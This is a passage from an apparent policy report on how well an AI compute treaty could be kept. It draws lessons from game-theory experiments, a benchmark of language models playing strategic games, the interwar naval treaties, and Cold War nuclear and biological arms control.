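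Precise knowledge of a threshold may also come too late. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. All 25 groups that knew they needed 100 tokens contributed that much. Only 64% of groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150, so certainty was not always enough when the sacrifice was large. Of the groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150.

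Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the true range was 145 to 155. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 36% reached 150. Groups could contribute at most 100 tokens in the second half, so those that had contributed little in the first half could not catch up. Parties to an AI treaty that set the cap too high could find it even harder to correct their mistake, because developers would still know how to build the systems that a lower cap would ban.

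The players in all of these games knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know how likely each threshold was. AI is closer to that case, because experts have no agreed probabilities for the level at which it becomes uncontrollable. Groups in the study did better when members signaled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

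### People playing rival companies

Players in the threshold games cannot get ahead of one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by contrast, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants race in pairs, each playing a company. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move 1.5 steps and earn 1.4 more points. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

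A winner who had played unsafely risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even with the 90% maximum, a player who played unsafely once in nine rounds, against a rival who always played safe, won the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. If both players always played safe, each got 59. A treaty faces a similar problem if a violation too small to cause much danger is enough to win a close race.

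Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted more care at 90%. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced, but the rival's last move did predict unsafe play. When the two players were level and a player had just played safely, the odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

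The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, and the patterns do not prove that one player's move caused the other's. The players also had no agreement to keep, and their recklessness endangered only their own winnings. Still, the results fit both the idea that a suspected breach could lead a rival to breach too and the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard races against a leader that pauses.

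### War games

War games can include things these experiments leave out, such as advisers who disagree and evidence nobody can interpret. In one RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president on how to respond to a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace to a culprit. After making their recommendations, they received an update set about a week later. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people.

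Although the exercise concerned a crisis rather than a treaty, a government that suspected a secret breakout would also have to act before it knew who had done what. In other exercises, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu in an AI race. A few of these begin with a pause already agreed. Such games are better for finding options that planners had overlooked than for estimating how often rivals would comply. The organizers decide what each move achieves, so a game in which cheating succeeds may mostly reflect their views about inspections.

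### AI models as players and advisers

Governments may also consult AI models about whether to keep an agreement. *GT-HarmBench* tests how models choose in 1,535 scenarios built from classic games. The scenarios are based on 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 identified the risks that involve several parties, matched them to games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and wrote a scenario for each match. It also graded the scenarios for realism and correct structure, and about 85% passed. Two people then classified 30 of the scenarios without seeing the payoffs, and agreed with each other on 26.

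Each model played both sides of every scenario. Across 15 models, 61% of the choices led to the best total outcome for the two sides. The percentages for some of the models were:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
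| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

Two governments that asked different models about the same treaty could therefore get opposite advice. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. These results come from each model playing against itself, so cooperative models never faced uncooperative ones. When different models played each other, the results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

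The wording of the scenarios also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken less often, by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers gave only the numbers, with no story, models chose the selfish equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. An official who described a treaty to a model as a table of payoffs might get more aggressive advice than one who described the weapons and the people at risk.

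The researchers then added text describing ways to help the two sides cooperate, and tested six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, models that learned from a contract or friendly message that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. If rivals saw an AI race as a game of Chicken, one side's promise to stop could tempt the other to continue, unless the other side expected a response.

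A model may also choose an action without understanding the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models on the rules, the state of the race and the expected payoffs, then had them play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. Models that could recite the rules sometimes got the state of the race wrong or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for the two actions, could change how they played. Simulations that use language models in place of governments are therefore weak evidence of how governments would act, even when the models' choices look plausible.

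### Where people depart from the theory

People cooperated more than self-interested players would when the threshold was uncertain. In the game with a threshold between $0 and $240, Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would contribute about $11 in total, but groups contributed $101. That was close to the $107 that would have been best for the group, although it still left a 58% chance of disaster. The players could see every contribution at no cost, which is better monitoring than a treaty is likely to have.

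In the one-shot game with a threshold between 100 and 200, theory predicts that nobody buys any chips, but groups bought 77 on average. The students most often bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price, and rarely bought more at the higher price. Governments that behaved the same way would sign and obey the shallow kind of treaty that Downs and colleagues describe, but balk at a cap that required them to give up a lead.

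Many formal models predict that rivals will hold back once they consider the danger great enough, but the AI-race experiment gave a less hopeful result. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their game, the most successful strategy is to copy the rival after a first move that is unsafe when the maximum risk is 60% and safe when it is 90%. The players were not significantly more careful at 90% than at 60%, and the version of the model that fit them best assumed a lot of random behavior. Convincing leaders that the danger is greater might therefore change their conduct less than showing them that a rival is holding back.

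The AI models' results fit theory less well. Five of the 15 models in *GT-HarmBench*, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, reached the best joint outcome more often in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, where cooperation should be easier. They may be responding more to the moral tone of a story than to its incentives.

None of these experiments let players vote to loosen a binding limit, but the German students' proposed targets hint at how they might have voted. When the threshold was between 100 and 200, only about a third proposed the 200 chips that would have been best for everyone. Students explained in a questionnaire afterward that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to persuade others to contribute. Negotiators who expected some cheating might likewise propose a looser cap than they thought safe, hoping that more states would respect it.

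## Naval arms limits between the wars: compliance, substitution and escape clauses

From 1923 to 1936 the main naval powers competed under treaties that set numerical limits on warship tonnage and gun caliber, much as a compute treaty would limit the number of operations. The powers were free to build whatever the treaties did not cover.

### What the Washington Treaty limited

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the most powerful warships of the time. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits the total tonnage of each fleet, the size of each ship and the caliber of its guns.

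| Type of ship | US and Britain, total tons each | Japan | France and Italy, each | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 27,000, with two exceptions each | 8 inches |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10,000 | 8 inches |

The treaty also listed the ships that the three largest navies had to scrap. The American list had 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building another capital ship until November 1931.

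No inspectors checked compliance. Each power told the others the dates, tonnage and main dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) explains that this seemed enough because warships were easy to measure, hard to hide and slow to build, and merchant ships could not readily replace them.

The powers had good reasons to sign. The Western countries were coming out of a recession and wanted to spend less, and Britain could not have won a building race against American industry. Japan began the talks with 55% as many capital ships as the United States but only 18% of American economic output, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*, so an open race would probably have left it further behind. Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American tonnage in return for a freeze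 on new American and British bases across much of the western Pacific. Hall judged that the freeze assured Japan of superiority in the waters off China.

### Competition moves to cruisers

Cruisers were smaller, faster warships used for scouting and for protecting trade. Because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, navies competed to build the most powerful ship that did not count as a capital ship. They built heavy cruisers, with 8-inch guns and a displacement close to 10,000 tons. According to Hall, the treaty limits almost entirely determined the design.

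A later treaty, signed in London in 1930, shows how close to the 10,000-ton limit navies built their heavy cruisers. It counts fifteen American ships as 150,000 tons, exactly 10,000 each. It allows Britain fifteen totalling 146,800 tons, about 9,800 each, and Japan twelve totalling 108,400 tons, about 9,000 each. Some ships came out lighter than planned, including the first two American ones, at about 9,100 tons. Britain's naval command had always thought 10,000 tons excessive for a cruiser, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Smaller Cruisers* (1936), but it built cruisers of that size too.

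The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany's largest ships to 10,000 tons but allowed them bigger guns than cruisers carried, so Germany built "pocket battleships" with 11-inch guns on cruiser-sized hulls.

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers but failed to agree. The United States and Britain each proposed a limit that suited the fleet it already wanted. According to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2019), the Americans wanted a limit of around 250,000 tons, which fit the number of cruisers they planned to build. The British wanted 70 cruisers to protect their trade routes, many of them smaller and cheaper than the American type. If all 70 had displaced 7,500 tons, the size Britain proposed for light cruisers, they would have totalled 525,000 tons, more than twice the American figure. By 1929, Hall writes, the two countries were on the brink of a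 race in cruisers.

Some of the substitution helped the navies. During the pause in battleship building, the aircraft carrier was the only large ship that naval architects could work on, and it proved more useful than the battleship. The treaties did not limit radar or anti-submarine equipment, which also mattered more than guns in the Second World War.

### Closing the gap in 1930

The London Treaty of 1930 gave the United States, Britain and Japan totals for every important class of smaller warship. These are the limits in tons, from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*:

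| Class | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan's total was 70% of the American one, higher than the 60% it had accepted for capital ships. The treaty also closed a loophole in the definition of aircraft carriers that had left those of 10,000 tons or less out of the totals. But it exempted warships of up to 600 tons, and a light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one if it carried smaller guns. France and Italy did not accept the new totals, because France would not concede equality to Italy.

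The totals barely constrained the United States and Britain, which kept their smaller warships near the old levels for four years, well below the limit. Their governments wanted to save money and expected the next conference to lower the limits again. Japan built close to its limit in every class. As a result, Hall finds, it had more cruisers than the United States for as long as the treaty lasted, and more submarines than either rival. Under an AI treaty with a generous cap, the follower could likewise build up to the cap while the leader stayed at the same level.

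### Ships heavier than their owners declared

Navies cheated more on the weight of their ships than on the number. Japan declared that the heavy cruisers of its Nachi and Atago classes, begun in the 1920s, displaced 10,000 tons, the treaty limit, but Hall cites reports that they displaced some 3,000 tons more. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers displaced between 11,300 and 11,700 tons. The German pocket battleships exceeded their own limit by about 600 tons.

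Foreign observers who counted the cruisers in a harbor still had no way to weigh them. Checking a ship against the limit was harder still because the treaty's "standard" displacement excluded fuel, and an outsider would have had to guess how much was on board. Small excesses may also have been honest mistakes. If American designers could finish 900 tons under the limit, others could presumably finish a few hundred over it by accident. An excess of 3,000 tons is much harder to explain as a mistake.

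This cheating had little effect, because it gave ships more armor or firepower for duels with other ships, and the Second World War had few of those. The treaties ended because Japan openly refused to renew them, not because of cheating.

### Japan's demand for parity

The 1930 treaty caused a political crisis in Japan, where the navy and nationalists regarded a lower ratio as an insult. To get the treaty ratified, the government promised the navy more money. Civilians then lost control of the navy, and by 1932 a militarist government was in power. Under its building programs of 1931 and 1934, Japan tried to build as many ships as possible while appearing to comply, and it scheduled many for completion in 1937, just after the treaties could expire.

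In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a "common upper limit" for all the main powers. Its foreign ministry argued that advances in ships and aircraft had made the old ratios unsafe, according to *Full Security*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. *Japan to Act*, in the same archive, reports that Hiroshi Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, said Japan would scrap half its navy in exchange for a common limit.

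But equal fleets would not have given the countries equal security. Britain had to guard sea routes around the world and the United States had two oceans to defend, while Japan could keep its whole fleet near home. Hull (1934) made this objection for the American government in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. Both positions were reasonable given each side's concerns, but no ratio could satisfy both.

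Japan then left the Washington Treaty as its terms allowed. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to end it. In a note to the US government, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and was acting alone because they had refused. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, an American diplomat warned against blaming Japan for "something she has a legal right to do."

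Two years' notice was a useful warning because the Washington Treaty's schedule allowed three years to build a capital ship. The other parties could start responding before Japan finished a battleship it began after giving notice. Finke estimates that a frontier data center can be built in about four months, so an AI treaty could give the same protection with a much shorter notice period, but only if the departing party had not already built the data center for a permitted use.

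### The escalator clause

Japan walked out of the next London conference within weeks, and only the United States and Britain were willing to keep the limits on total fleet size, according to Senate testimony reproduced by ibiblio, an online library. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936 therefore limited each ship but not the size of the fleet. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches. It also required each party to describe a new ship to the others at least four months before starting to build it.

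Japan was now free to build anything, so the treaty's parties needed a way to respond. The 1930 treaty already had an "escalator" clause, which let a party exceed its totals if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. The other parties could then increase theirs in proportion. Britain had long declined to use the clause against France and Italy for fear of upsetting the balance with Japan and the United States. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that Britain invoked it in 1936 to keep more than 150,000 tons of destroyers, and that Japan and the United States followed.

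The clause in the 1936 treaty worked in steps:

1. An outside power authorizes, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A party that wants to respond tells the others how far it means to depart from the limits, and why.
3. The parties consult, aiming to keep any departure as small as possible.
4. After three months, each may depart from the limits as far as it thinks its security requires, unless they have agreed otherwise.

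A separate clause covered other changes of circumstances, but it only let a party alter its building program for the current year.

The 14-inch gun limit was the first to rise. Under the treaty, it would return to 16 inches if any of the original Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. The British planned to tell Japan that it was the only important naval power still opposed, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose before the treaty came into force that July.

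Early in 1938 the three governments heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time reported, and asked Japan whether this was true. The foreign secretary told the British parliament that Japan had refused to give information or assurances, or to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

American officials disagreed about how to respond. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, from the State Department, records that the navy wanted the United States to invoke the escalator clause alone and for every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, wanted to act together with Britain and only for ships the United States would actually build. He also pointed out that nobody could certify that Japan had exceeded the limit, and preferred the weaker clause. The secretary of state chose the escalator clause. In *The Secretary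 of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) conceded that there was no completely convincing evidence of an oversized ship, and based the American case on Japan's refusal to answer.

The suspicion was correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. Japan kept this secret, but it wasn't cheating, because it was no longer bound by any treaty limit.

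The United States formally invoked the clause on April 1, 1938, according to *Naval Force* on Papers Past. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded them. The United States, Britain and France then negotiated a new limit. The Americans had wanted no limit. British naval officials had wanted about 42,000 tons, enough for a well-balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns, according to a cable summarized in an FBI file on The Black Vault, a document archive. On June 30 the three countries agreed on 45,000 tons, 29% above the old limit. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure on which they could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would too.

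### Whether the clause kept the treaty alive

There is some evidence that it did. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day, and Italy joined the treaty that December, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). The three months of consultation also produced a numerical limit, although the strongest party had wanted none. Without a legal way to respond to Japan, the United States would probably have left or broken the treaty.

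But the clause made it easy to lift a limit without proof, and it gave Japan an excuse to build bigger ships. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that Japanese naval circles said they would have to do so if the Americans did, although the *Yamato* was already under construction.

Hall offers a third view, that the agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on their signatories' behavior because they allowed governments to do what they wished and forbade only what they would not or could not do anyway. If so, the clause changed little, because the agreements already restrained governments very little. The question lost its practical importance when war began in September 1939, before any navy had finished a ship designed to the new limit.

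Hall's argument is convincing about the limits as a whole but a little too strong about the clause. Britain preferred smaller battleships but accepted a higher limit to keep the United States in the agreement. Under the clause, the members stayed together by giving up much of what they had agreed to. Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses predicts this trade-off.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

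Defenders of the naval treaties say they saved money and delayed an arms race. Skeptics say the treaties held only while no power wanted much more than they allowed. Hall's evidence mostly supports the skeptics, except on capital ships, where it supports the defenders.

The powers at Washington set the limit for capital ships well below what they already had, and their fleets then followed it closely. They saved the cost of replacing old battleships for more than a decade, though the savings are uncertain because Congress might never have paid for all the ships on the American scrapping list. Design also slowed down. A warship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier. Hall says this was true of no other peacetime period of that length in the past century.

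Hall concludes that the totals for smaller warships did not truly constrain any power before the end of 1936, because Japan evaded them where it needed to, and Britain and the United States could use the escalator clause. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the Washington treaty was a fairly deep agreement for capital ships, while the London treaty was a shallow one for smaller warships.

A limit that requires little restraint can still ease a rivalry by showing each side how much the other plans to build. Hall credits the London Treaty with preventing a cruiser race that Britain and the United States were about to start. A separate agreement in the 1930s did not slow Germany's naval building at all, but it let Britain know how large a navy Germany was aiming for, and Britain did not fear a navy of that size. Hall thinks this very probably kept Britain from wasting money on battleships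 when it needed that money for aircraft.

The timing supports the skeptics, because governments reached the agreements of 1922 and 1930 when they had no serious conflicts with one another and saw no immediate threat from outside. Once Japan wanted to expand in China and Germany began to rearm, the limits either rose or lapsed. The treaties may even have weakened support for arms limits in Japan by discrediting the politicians who signed them.

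### What carries over to a cap on compute

Capping the size of each training run but not the number of runs would repeat the cruiser problem. Developers would keep their largest runs just under the limit and compete over how many they could do and how much they could get out of each. The drafters would need to decide in advance whether to limit the total as well.

The naval treaties also lasted longer because technology moved slowly. The Washington powers planned to review their limits after eight years to account for new inventions. Scher and colleagues want a technical body to follow trends and adjust the thresholds of their compute cap as needed. Algorithms improve severalfold a year, so any fixed threshold would be meaningless after eight years.

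With few orders in the 1920s, some British naval shipyards closed or turned to merchant ships, and only one supplier of heavy guns and armor remained. This made a sudden breakout from the limits harder, but also slowed Britain's response when other countries rearmed. If a treaty capped only training, AI companies' capacity for a breakout would instead keep growing, as in Gan's model.

In 1938 the United States could not prove that Japan had exceeded 35,000 tons, even though a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard. Proof would be harder to get under an AI treaty with an escalator clause, because a secret training run might take weeks and leave nothing visible from outside. If parties could raise the cap whenever an outsider refused to answer questions, outsiders could undo the treaty by staying silent. Requiring firm proof would avoid that, but the parties might get the proof too late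 to respond.

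## Nuclear and biological arms control: what held, what was broken and how far the comparison reaches

The interwar naval powers had no inspectors, and within about fifteen years their limits had risen or lapsed. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited far more destructive weapons. At first they monitored each other only from a distance, but later they sent inspectors as well. They also joined a ban on biological weapons, although nobody could check compliance with it. They kept competing under all of these agreements, but by different means.

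| Agreement | What it limited | How competition acted on it | How the other side found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests anywhere but underground | Substitution | Both sides did it openly |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Substitution | Both sides did it openly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Cheating | An accident and a defector |
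| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Cheating, then withdrawal | Intelligence on missile tests |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons ready for use | Suspension, then expiry | Public announcements |

Substitution here means competing in whatever an agreement leaves unlimited, as the naval powers did with cruisers.

### Nuclear tests move underground

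In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections each side would accept to tell explosions from earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and about two-thirds of all their tests came after the treaty.

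The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but did little to slow the development of new warheads. So whether substitution defeats a limit depends on which danger the limit is meant to reduce. An AI treaty that banned the release of powerful models but not their training could keep them away from terrorists while companies continued to build them in private.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), there is no known clear, prominent case of cheating on a nuclear test ban. The most likely exception is a suspected test in 1979, for which the evidence is mixed. Nuclear explosions are hard to hide. An international network of sensors, planned to have 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

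### More warheads on each missile

SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes for the Soviet Union. Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its maximum number of tubes. Satellites could count the silos, which was important because the Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage.

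The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Both countries were developing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. These are the numbers of launchers and warheads for land and submarine missiles, from the tables of Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*:

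| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| American launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| American missile warheads | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| Soviet launchers | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 2,005 | 6,003 |

The United States added about 3,200 missile warheads but no launchers. The Soviet Union tripled its total, mostly by putting more warheads on each missile. The Pentagon's public estimates of both arsenals were lower, but they show the same pattern.

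This buildup had begun before the agreement, so the agreement did not cause it. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin trace its origins in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016). American officials chose to put MIRVs on submarine missiles in 1965, partly because the warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defenses and partly because they made more missiles unnecessary. In 1969 opponents of the program failed to halt testing while a ban was still possible. The first American missiles with MIRVs were ready for use in June 1970. Another treaty signed in 1972 strictly limited missile defenses, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries kept deploying them.

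The United States was well ahead in this technology, so a loophole for it may have looked like an advantage. But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. By 1978 the Soviet Union had about 3,200 warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 2,144 for the United States, which still had more warheads overall.

Satellites could not show how accurate the new Soviet missiles were. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) puts the figure at 350 to 400 meters, based on Soviet records. The difference mattered because only an accurate warhead can reliably destroy a missile in a hardened silo. Podvig calculates that even in 1991 the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying American silos as US intelligence had thought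 it was a decade earlier. By 1991 the United States had responded to the apparent threat with new missiles and a missile defense program.

The two countries did not agree on a limit for missiles with MIRVs until 1979, when SALT II set it at 1,320 each. The United States never ratified the treaty because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but the United States dropped its commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Norris and colleagues, who include bombers in their count, found that the two arsenals grew from about 10,200 long-range warheads in 1972 to 22,500 in 1986. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, wrote in 1983 that the only adequate solution was to try to eliminate multiple warheads.

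A cap on AI training compute would have the same weakness as SALT I. Inspectors could count chips as satellites counted silos, but developers could still find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. These gains would probably come faster than they did with missiles. Between 1972 and 1979, the number of warheads per launcher grew by a factor of 1.8 in the United States and 2.6 in the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues use a fairly low estimate that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient every year. Rivals who agreed on how many chips each had could also overestimate each other's algorithms, as American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and race in response.

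### A secret biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then expanded a secret weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

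In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

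The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and did not resume making them. It pressed Soviet leaders in private, and in 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Soviet cheating did not set off a race, probably because American nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack whatever the Soviet Union had hidden.

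Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. Without inspections, the American government had no convincing way to show that it was complying. In a stag hunt, such a false suspicion is enough to cause a breach. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway, so it is hard to know how much the suspicion mattered.

Members of the convention later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the draft would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheaters. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

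Among these cases, the Soviet program is the closest parallel to secret research on AI algorithms. Such research needs much less equipment than a large training run, and companies do similar work for ordinary commercial reasons. A treaty that banned some kinds of AI research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would have to rely partly on defectors and whistleblowers. In the Soviet case, Pasechnik defected a decade after the anthrax leak.

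### Elimination with inspectors on site

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so there was no numerical limit to dispute and no permitted stock in which to hide extra missiles. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

Each side told the other where its missiles were and when it destroyed them, and inspectors checked these reports by simple methods such as counting and measuring. Inspectors also watched the exits of some missile factories continuously. But they visited only declared sites, so each country had to use satellites and spies to look for secret ones. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty, but the ban continued.

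In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test some missiles at ranges over 500 km from a fixed launcher on land, if it did not intend to base them on land. Russia first tested the missile that way, then tested it from a mobile launcher at a range under 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said that the missile's range was under 500 km and accused the United States of its own violations.

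The United States spent about five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and then left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a missile of the banned range about two weeks later. American officials had also complained that China, which was outside the treaty, was building many such missiles. Russia's breach therefore gave the United States a justification for leaving, which some officials already favored.

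Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because it found the missile. The discovery took years, however, and did not save the treaty. Developers could use similar methods to evade a compute cap, such as dividing a forbidden training run into smaller runs, each below the limit, and combining the results. Inspectors would need to know how the runs fit together as well as how large each one was.

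### A limit that outlasted its inspections

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It objected that the United States wanted to inspect its nuclear sites while Western countries were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Both governments said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

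Before the suspension, the main disputes were about what counted toward the treaty's limits. The United States had modified 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers and no longer counted them. Russia called this illegitimate, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *The New START Treaty* (2026). A similar dispute could arise under an AI treaty if a company said it had converted chips from training models to serving customers.

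The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept and said a new agreement should include China. China refused to join. Its arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia wanted any wider agreement to cover Britain and France as well.

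The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and discussed nuclear weapons. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations had begun when Daryl Kimball assessed the meeting in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball thinks the three countries, with Britain and France, should freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

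The treaty ended because a third country was growing stronger and the United States no longer wanted a limit that applied only to itself and Russia. Neither the United States nor Russia accused the other of secretly building an arsenal far above the limits. An AI treaty between the United States and China could end for the same reason, probably much sooner, if developers elsewhere began to catch up.

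### How much the compliance record proves

Few arms agreements require verification. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that do, and only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War.

In each of the three kinds of nuclear agreement that Baker studied, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. But few states have tested these systems by cheating. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union or Russia is known to have tried to keep a secret long-range arsenal far above a verified limit. Baker notes that the record would not include a violation that was hidden well enough. Most states with nuclear weapons want others to know about them, since secret weapons deter nobody. A state with a forbidden AI system might prefer secrecy, for example to use the system for hacking or research, so undiscovered violations could be more common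 under an AI treaty.

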